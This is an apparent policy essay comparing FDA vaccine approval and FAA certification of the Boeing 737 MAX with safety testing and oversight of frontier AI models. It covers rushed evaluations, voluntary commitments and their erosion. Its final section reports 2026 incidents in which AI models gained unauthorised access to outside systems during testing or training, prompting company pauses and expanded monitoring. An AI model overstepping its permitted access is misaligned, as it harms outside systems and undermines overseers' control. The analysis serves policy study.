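The Covid-19 vaccines put the drug approval process under more pressure than almost any other product has. Thousands of people were dying every day, governments wanted to reopen their economies, and several companies were trying to be first. A vaccine typically takes around ten years to develop, but Pfizer and its partner BioNTech obtained American authorisation for theirs on 11 December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

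The vaccine developers saved much of that time by doing steps in parallel. Companies started preparing large trials while they were still collecting results from small ones, and regulators reviewed data as it came in. Factories made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies normally avoid this because they would have to throw the doses away if the trial failed, but governments had agreed to bear much of the financial risk. Earlier research on related viruses also gave the developers a head start.

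COVID-19 vaccine developers still ran the main test, a large trial comparing the vaccine with a placebo. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, and independent experts monitored the results of both. The FDA advised in June 2020 that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, with enough data to be confident that the true figure was above 30%.

In October 2020 the FDA added that half of the participants should be followed for at least two months after their last dose before it would consider emergency authorisation. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. The White House resisted the requirement, which made authorisation before the November election nearly impossible, but the FDA published it anyway. Pfizer had spoken of having results by the end of October. It announced them on 9 November and applied for authorisation on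 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data.

Companies couldn't shorten those two months by spending more. The requirement applied to every company seeking authorisation in the United States, so Moderna couldn't overtake Pfizer by waiting for less time. A federal declaration had given vaccine makers broad immunity from lawsuits, so fear of being sued is a poor explanation for why Pfizer waited. Reputation may have mattered more, because in September the heads of nine companies had publicly promised not to apply until a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective.

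Without such a gate, a government could approve a drug before knowing whether it works. Russia did this on 11 August 2020, when it approved the Sputnik V vaccine after trials in only 76 people and before the large trial had started. The vaccine later appeared highly effective in published results, so skipping a test doesn't always lead to a bad product.

Two months of follow-up could not reveal every side effect. If a trial gives a vaccine to 22,000 people and none has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about one in 7,300. In 2021, monitoring after authorisation showed that the vaccines sometimes caused inflammation of the heart, at a rate of roughly one in 10,000 among males in their late teens, the group most at risk.

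AI developers could copy some of this. An outside evaluator can prepare tests on an early version of a model and finish them on the final one. The European Code's example of 20 business days would work more like the two-month rule if an authority refused to let a model onto the market without those 20 days.

### Where AI models differ from medicines

AI developers face no general requirement to get approval before releasing a model, and a requirement copied from the FDA's might not work. The FDA and a drug company can agree in advance on what a trial should measure, such as deaths, heart attacks or cases of Covid-19. Researchers have no comparable measure of whether an AI model is safe. A model that fails to help testers design a pathogen may help a user who asks differently, and nobody knows exactly how test scores relate to the chance of disaster. A dangerous model could therefore pass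 every required test, or a regulator could block a harmless one because its test was badly designed.

The maker of an approved pill also needs permission for important changes to its ingredients or manufacturing process, so a trial from 2010 is still evidence about the pill a patient takes today. An AI developer, by contrast, may change its model every few weeks, and customers can connect it to new tools that give it abilities it didn't have during testing. An authority would have to decide which changes need a new review. Developers might delay security fixes if it reviewed every change, but if it reviewed only new models, they could avoid review by calling a major upgrade an update.

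A drug company can't profit from using an unapproved drug itself, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write software and help build the next model. Requiring approval only before sale would therefore leave the developer with part of its lead over competitors, and the most dangerous period might come before it applies for approval. To remove that advantage, a regulator would need rules for use inside the company, which is harder to monitor.

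The FDA also has the expertise to judge the evidence it demands. It employs thousands of people, including doctors and statisticians who have reviewed many similar drugs, and they do much of the checking themselves, whereas aviation regulators delegate much of it to manufacturers. Few people outside the leading AI companies have experience testing the most capable models, and those companies can pay far more than a government can. An AI regulator without such experts could require a report before release, but it would struggle to judge whether the report was thorough.

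## Aircraft certification and airline safety

New airliners, like new drugs, need a regulator's approval before they can be sold. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants this approval, but the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Aviation is therefore a test of how well requiring approval before sale works when the company in a hurry to sell also supplies most of the inspectors.

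### How an aircraft gets its certificate

The manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. It and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test, simulator session or flight test. The manufacturer also estimates how often each system could fail and how serious the result would be. A failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA separately approves the factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate.

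A manufacturer that updates an existing aircraft can apply for an amended certificate, and unchanged parts can often stay under older rules. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA let Boeing leave out a crew-alerting system that has been common in newly certified aircraft since 1982, because Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive.

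Boeing selects some of its engineers to judge, on the FAA's behalf, whether a design complies with the rules. These "authorized representatives" remain on Boeing's payroll. Around the time of the MAX crashes, Boeing had roughly 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by late 2016.

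The FAA would need many more engineers to do this certification work itself, and the people who designed a system usually understand it best. An AI authority would have the same reasons to let developers' staff judge their company's tests. But an authorized representative who objects may annoy the managers who control their career. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

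### The race against the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo, a version of its small airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing was planning an entirely new small aircraft for later in the decade. In January 2011 the head of its commercial division told employees he couldn't see a compelling case for putting new engines on the 737.

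A few months later, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told Boeing it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By August, Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines and had commitments for 496 of the planes. An industry analyst put the cost of developing it at about $3 billion, compared with around $10 billion for a new design.

Boeing told airlines that pilots who already flew the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. It was confident enough to agree to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on the firm orders, and at least $391 million if Southwest exercised every option.

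Senior managers at Boeing kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, to save money, the company cut 2,000 hours from avionics regression testing, which checks that a change to the electronics hasn't broken something else. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours on an engineering simulator. Nobody knows whether those hours would have exposed the fault that later mattered.

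### What Boeing withheld

The MAX's larger engines sat in a different position from the old ones and made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a fuselage sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

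In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots react within four seconds. Boeing engineers recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing replied that it had no obligation to share the documents.

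In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, emphasising that it was a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan.

Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. Within hours, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. That August, the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours.

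A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, which pushed the Lion Air plane's nose down more than 20 times. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including poor maintenance, the crew's responses, and the aircraft's design and certification. A correctly repaired sensor would probably have saved the Lion Air flight, but the design left every other MAX exposed to the same kind of failure.

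### Why the FAA missed it

Some of what Boeing withheld wasn't clearly a violation. The committee accepts that not every failure by an authorized representative to pass on information broke an FAA rule, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with regulations. More inspections or larger fines for breaking existing rules would not have prevented withholding that broke no rule. However, Boeing did admit to a crime, conspiracy to defraud the government, in the U.S. Department of Justice's case *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2021) summarises the admission as concealing changes to MCAS from the FAA group that evaluated pilot training.

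The FAA's structure made the concealment easier because its pilot training specialists and its engineers worked in different offices that communicated poorly. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, including lightning protection on the 787. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so some of its judgments may reflect their party's view of regulation, but it quotes Boeing's internal emails and test records for most of the central facts.

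Even after the first crash, the FAA was reluctant to use its strongest power, grounding the aircraft. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

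A sharp threshold in the training rule strengthened Boeing's incentive to conceal. Boeing owed Southwest at least $200 million if MCAS was important enough to require simulator training, but nothing if it was a minor addition. The European Code's exemption from external evaluation for "similarly safe or safer" models creates a comparable threshold for AI. A developer that discovers a new ability late in testing would have a reason to describe it as a small extension of an old one. Authorities could reduce this problem by requiring developers to hand over every alarming result, including those from tests that no rule required.

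Congress took roughly that approach to aircraft in December 2020. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gave the FAA a role in choosing authorized representatives, and created penalties for managers who interfere with the representatives' work.

### Fines, a grounding and a production cap

| Action | Size | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding, March 2019 to November 2020 | 20 months without US passenger flights, about $20 billion in costs to Boeing | Redesigned software and compulsory simulator training |
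| Criminal settlement, January 2021 | $243.6 million penalty, plus about $2.3 billion in compensation | Prosecutors declared a breach in May 2024 |
| Production cap, January 2024 | 38 MAX aircraft a month | 42 a month from October 2025, then approval for 47 in 2026 |
| Second criminal settlement, 2025 | About $1.1 billion, including a new $243.6 million fine | The court dismissed the charge |
| FAA fine, proposed September 2025 | $3.1 million | No clear effect so far |

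Press reports put Boeing's 2021 settlement over the 737 Max at more than $2.5 billion, but most of that was compensation. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) breaks it down into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Prosecutors set the penalty equal to Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain doesn't deter a company that thinks it might not get caught, because the expected fine is then smaller than the gain.

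The true gain was probably larger, because a simulator requirement might have led some airlines to buy from Airbus instead. Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX when the FAA certified it. If Boeing had lost 3% of those orders because of the requirement, at an assumed price of $50 million per plane, it would have lost $5.4 billion in revenue, about 22 times the penalty.

Under a three-year agreement, Boeing avoided prosecution on condition that it improved its compliance. In January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing's workers had left out the four bolts that should have held it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a blog post by the lawyer for families of victims of earlier 737 MAX crashes, recounts that prosecutors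 decided in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing disagreed, and no court ruled on whether it had.

Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal, and prosecutors later dropped their demand for a plea. The 2025 replacement agreement required another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes (Reuters, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge that November but warned that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

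The two criminal fines together come to twice the estimated saving, so they would deter a similar company only if it put its chance of getting caught above 50%. Prosecutors defended the settlement by pointing out that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). That risk was real, because in 2022 a jury had acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only employee prosecutors charged over the MAX.

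Shareholders have also had little success. They sued Boeing over the exit panel failure, accusing it of overstating its commitment to safety, but an appeals court ruled in July 2026 that they couldn't sue as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that a Delaware court dismissed a separate suit against current and former directors and officers.

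### Which of these changed Boeing's conduct

The evidence is strongest for the grounding. Boeing had resisted simulator training for years, and its chief technical pilot wrote in 2017 that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require it. In January 2020, while the fleet was grounded, Boeing itself recommended simulator training. It also redesigned MCAS so that the system compared both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* notes that the FAA lifted the grounding only after Boeing made significant safety upgrades. Each month of the grounding cost Boeing money, and the company could end it only by fixing the aircraft.

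The grounding corrected one design but did not make the factory reliable. A senior plant supervisor had warned in June 2018 that schedule pressure was damaging quality, and the missing bolts showed that the factory still had serious manufacturing problems more than five years later. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing. It also criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems in how workers recorded the removal of parts.

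The production cap targeted manufacturing, requiring Boeing to satisfy FAA inspectors before it could build more aircraft. At $50 million per aircraft, building five more a month adds $3 billion a year in revenue. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that the FAA reviewed Boeing's production lines extensively before allowing it to build 47 a month. Boeing had once hoped to build 57 a month at its main MAX factory, but chief executive Kelly Ortberg said the factory can't reach that rate "with our current safety and quality processes". Boeing is adding a production line elsewhere instead.

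That sounds like a company putting quality before speed, although Ortberg was speaking to investors and had good reason to reassure them. The cap also restricted Boeing less than it seems. Boeing built fewer than 38 MAX aircraft a month for most of 2024, partly because of a strike, and reached the limit only around May 2025. By September 2026, slow wing production was delaying its efforts to hold a steady 47 a month, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing had also replaced its senior leadership after the panel failure, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*, so any improvement can't be attributed to the cap alone.

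The FAA's ordinary fines seem to have had very little effect on Boeing. The company paid $12 million in 2015 and promised to improve its compliance, then paid another $6.6 million in 2021, mostly for failing to keep that promise. In 2025, the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for alleged safety violations and interference with the independence of safety officials. That is about 25 minutes of sales at Boeing's 2024 revenue of $66.5 billion. The FAA alleged that in one case a Boeing employee pressed an authorized representative to approve an aircraft that didn't meet the standards so that the company could deliver it on schedule. The alleged pressure came after the crashes, the 2020 law and the first criminal settlement.

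This is one company's experience, and the government's actions overlapped, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Boeing also changed after 346 deaths, which would have affected its managers and customers even without government action. Still, the pattern fits the earlier argument that an order blocking sales works better than a fine the company can treat as a cost.

### Did competition make flying less safe?

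The MAX crashes were an exception to a long improvement in airline safety. *Airline safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that passengers worldwide had a one in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a flight in 1968–1977, and a one in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022, about 39 times lower. The later period includes both MAX crashes.

In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes, and airlines began competing much harder on price. Accident rates kept falling, but better engines, collision warnings and pilot training were improving safety at the same time, and the government kept its safety rules. The falling rates therefore don't prove that competition is harmless. The record is evidence that intense competition and rising safety can coexist under inspection, but we can't tell from it what airlines would have done without inspectors.

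In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits tended to be followed by more accidents and incidents, particularly at the smaller airlines. Financial pressure may have led airlines to spend less on maintenance, training or experienced staff. But weak management could also cause both low profits and accidents, and fatal crashes are rare enough that a few can change the results.

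Barnett and Higgins (1989) found a higher risk of death on jets flown by airlines that entered after deregulation, while Kanafani and Keeler (1989) found no clear difference in safety between new and established carriers. Madsen (2013) complicated Rose's finding in *Perils and Profits*. Using later American data, he found that accidents and incidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. A manager just short of a target can reach it with a small saving on safety, which wouldn't be enough for one far below it. If AI developers behave similarly, they may be most tempted to shorten tests when they are almost level with a competitor.

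Passengers can't inspect an airliner's maintenance, just as customers can't inspect an AI developer's tests. Passengers do learn about crashes, but Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that the fall in an airline's share price after a serious accident was far smaller than the total harm. Reputation alone therefore gave airlines too little reason to prevent accidents.

### Immunity for honest mistakes

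Airlines and regulators also rely on people reporting their own errors. In December 1974 a TWA flight descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't receive the warning.

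Since 1976 pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because people were unlikely to admit mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. NASA removes names and identifying details before sharing what it learns. It has received more than two million reports, many about events that no inspector would have seen, such as misheard instructions, confusing charts and near misses.

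In return, the FAA doesn't fine people or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation that they report within ten days, provided it hasn't found them in violation during the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. If the FAA discovers the violation in another way, it may still record it, but without imposing these penalties.

A change of law in Denmark suggests that fear of punishment can keep many incidents from being reported. Air traffic controllers there filed about 15 incident reports in the year before a 2001 law gave them confidentiality and protection from punishment, and more than 900 in the year after. The law also made it an offence not to report an incident, so these protections may not explain the whole increase. More reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents, and no controlled study has measured how many crashes reporting systems like this prevent.

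Reporting systems that offer immunity depend partly on the threat of punishment, because immunity is valuable only to someone who might otherwise face a penalty. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude files a report partly because it protects their licence. If the FAA never suspended licences, pilots would lose that reason to report. Regulators also need sanctions for people who break rules on purpose, since those people have no honest mistake to report.

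Immunity for companies is riskier. In 2007 Southwest used a separate FAA programme to disclose that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The programme spared airlines a fine if they stopped the violation immediately, but Southwest kept flying the planes for days, and an FAA supervisor knew. Two FAA inspectors reported this to Congress, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

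An AI version might protect an evaluator who discovers that a faulty tool made a model look less capable than it was, but not a manager who deliberately cancelled the last two weeks of testing. A neutral body could warn other developers that use the same tool without naming the company, though with so few frontier developers, rivals might guess which one it was.

### When failures are hard to see

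Plane crashes are almost impossible to hide, which gives aviation regulators an advantage that AI regulators may lack. Investigators recover flight recorders from the wreckage, and in the United States they work for an agency that has no role in certifying aircraft. When two nearly new planes of the same model crash within five months, people look for a common cause. Without the crashes, the test pilot's ten-second result might never have become public.

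Poor AI testing could go unnoticed for much longer than poor aircraft testing. If a model helps someone plan an attack, the police may never learn which model it was, or whether the person would have managed without it. A developer's conversation logs could serve as a kind of flight recorder, but only if the developer keeps them and runs the model on its own computers. If someone downloads the model's weights and runs it elsewhere, the developer has no logs of what they did with it.

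Airlines also operate tens of millions of flights a year, so minor failures occur often enough for regulators to study them before anyone dies. If the main danger from an AI model is a rare catastrophe, the first visible failure could be the catastrophe that testing was supposed to prevent. An AI regulator would need to collect the equivalent of near misses, such as dangerous answers that a developer's filters blocked just before they reached users, and developers would have to be willing to report them.

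## How AI developers have tested without fines

Until August 2025, no European or American law backed by fines required frontier developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. They tested because they had promised to or because they thought it wise. How well they tested in that period is the baseline for measuring any effect of enforcement, since fines can't prevent cuts to testing that developers wouldn't have made anyway.

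Outsiders can't see most cuts to safety testing, so what the public knows about how developers have tested without fines comes from leaks, the dates on system cards and the companies' own announcements.

### Reports of shortened tests

The best-supported case is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the White House the previous summer that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply its new procedure for catastrophic risks. In a July 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three unnamed people said that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

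A representative of OpenAI's testing team confirmed that the evaluations took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had done dry runs beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders to launch an earlier version, which it had already tested, if the results were alarming. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

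Two former employees criticised the company by name. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had left in February, so he can't have seen the GPT-4o tests firsthand.

One week is five business days, a quarter of the 20 that the European Code now gives as an example. But the Code's period includes time to design and debug the tests, so some of OpenAI's preparation would count towards it. Nobody has shown that a rival caused the rush. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which hints at competitive pressure, but companies also set launch dates for other reasons.

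In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and described the tests as less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that GPT-4's evaluators had six months in 2023, while some evaluators of newer models had less than a week.

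OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated four days after the report, is consistent with that explanation. Every covered model goes through automated tests, but slower work such as laboratory studies happens only if an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, asks for it. An automated test can finish overnight without being any weaker. But it can't replace a month of experts probing a model for unexpected behavior, and one current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless".

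Longer tests don't always give a clear answer either. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. It adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer that waited for them might never release a model while that model was still competitive.

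### Late and missing system cards

The public can verify some lapses. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing that release as experimental, and published its model card (Google's name for a system card) about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said the model didn't need a card because it wasn't a frontier model.

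A day later, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". That promise covers only the models that OpenAI decides are frontier models. California's law now defines the term by computing power, which leaves a developer less room to decide which models count.

A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, since Google may have finished testing before release and then taken three weeks to write up the results. But users and outside researchers had no way of knowing whether it had. In under four months, three leading developers each released a model without a card, even though anyone could notice. Drug trial sponsors were similarly lax about posting results when nobody fined them.

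In its April 2025 update, OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules. The change means fewer required tests, but it isn't clearly corner-cutting, because OpenAI made it publicly and gave a reason.

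All of these cases are now history, since they concern models that the same companies have long since replaced. They also differ in how well anyone can prove them:

| Claim | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week | May 2024 | Documented, since OpenAI's representative confirmed it |
| Leaders' launch date put pressure on safety staff | May 2024 | Unnamed sources, plus general criticism from former employees |
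| OpenAI cut testing time from months to days | By April 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| Google and xAI published cards weeks late, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 | March to August 2025 | Documented by public dates |
| Competition caused these lapses | 2024 and 2025 | Inferred |

### What developers promise to do if rivals are careless

The companies' own policies address competition more openly. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if the company can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

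The clause applies to safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and doesn't allow OpenAI to skip tests. A reasonable argument for it is that if a rival's unprotected model already helps people make weapons, a strict filter on OpenAI's model may only send them to the rival.

The drawback is that the least careful developer can lower the standard for the others. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on a ten-point scale, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 4 and still be more protective than its rival, as long as it judged that the overall risk would barely change. OpenAI would also have to find out how good its rival's safeguards are, which is as difficult for a competitor as for a regulator.

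In February 2026 Anthropic went further, turning the most demanding protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The first version of the policy, published in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes that promise as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

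Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it acknowledges that this hadn't yet happened. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

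Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

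In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, replies that making such specific commitments was a mistake, and prefers publicly stated goals. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, softens the change slightly by adding that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but the decision is left entirely to Anthropic.

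The rewrite also added some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, have outsiders review it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has had to approve the choice of reviewers. This gives some protection against the problem in Gujarat, where factories picked their own auditors. But since July the company has had to show the unredacted reports to only 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, so fewer people can notice if a published report leaves out something important.

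Anthropic dropped its pledge less than eight weeks after California began penalising developers that break their own frameworks. The law may have contributed, since such penalties give developers a reason to promise less. But Anthropic didn't give that as a reason, and it covers its duties under the law in a separate document. OpenAI published its own separate document in May 2026, and says that it covers "emerging legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). If courts accept that division, a company could break its more ambitious voluntary policy without breaking the framework that the law enforces.

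### Scores for keeping promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed checklist to score 16 companies on the eight commitments the companies had made in 2023. They gave credit only for conduct that the companies had disclosed publicly. The average score was roughly half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

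A company that protects its weights well but keeps quiet about it would also score zero, so the method partly measures how much companies publish. It can also miss bad testing, because public documents rarely show how long a test took. OpenAI got the highest score about a year after it squeezed GPT-4o's tests into a week.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers from A to F in its AI Safety Index. The highest overall grade in either of its 2025 editions was a C+. A low grade doesn't necessarily mean poor testing, because the experts rely on public information and the companies' survey answers, and they also grade areas such as governance and long-term safety research. Both editions came out before the events of 2026.

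### The pauses of 2026

Between July and November 2026, leading developers slowed some of their work without any authority fining them. They made most of these decisions because their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing or training.

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet tools | It restored a limited path "fairly quickly", then reviewed the rest one by one |
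| After 30 July | Anthropic | Testing its models on cybersecurity problems | Unstated |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra, its next model, that missed new security rules | Many tasks still paused on 18 August |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at the time |
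| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It still gave this as an example of a withheld model on 18 November |

Most of the August entries come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Anthropic entry is from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the 11-day figure is from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a later OpenAI post.

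OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer will act on unwelcome test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A developer willing to ignore its tests whenever a launch was near could have released the model and kept quiet.

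These decisions also took money and time. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If that activity cost $100 million, a hypothetical figure, monitoring it would cost $20 million, or 20 times California's maximum fine for one violation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

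OpenAI has in effect built an approval gate inside the company. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, saying that teams can't continue with their work for "as long as it takes to get there". The November post describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. Unlike a drug company seeking FDA approval, OpenAI writes the standard and decides whether its own model meets it. In August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

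The pauses were narrower than some headlines suggested. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that product work, most deployment and most research continued in August. The length of Astra's delay is also hard to judge, because OpenAI hadn't announced when it planned to release the model. Nearly everything known about the pauses comes from the companies.

Some AI developers have reduced safety testing. When Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, it lost a source of information about what those models could do. OpenAI's September halt covered evaluations as well as training. Stopping a test that might harm outsiders is sensible, but a regulator who counted completed tests would record a decline in testing. In August, OpenAI limited the loss of safety testing by moving its safety and alignment work to more secure systems before its other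 work.

### Why the companies slowed down

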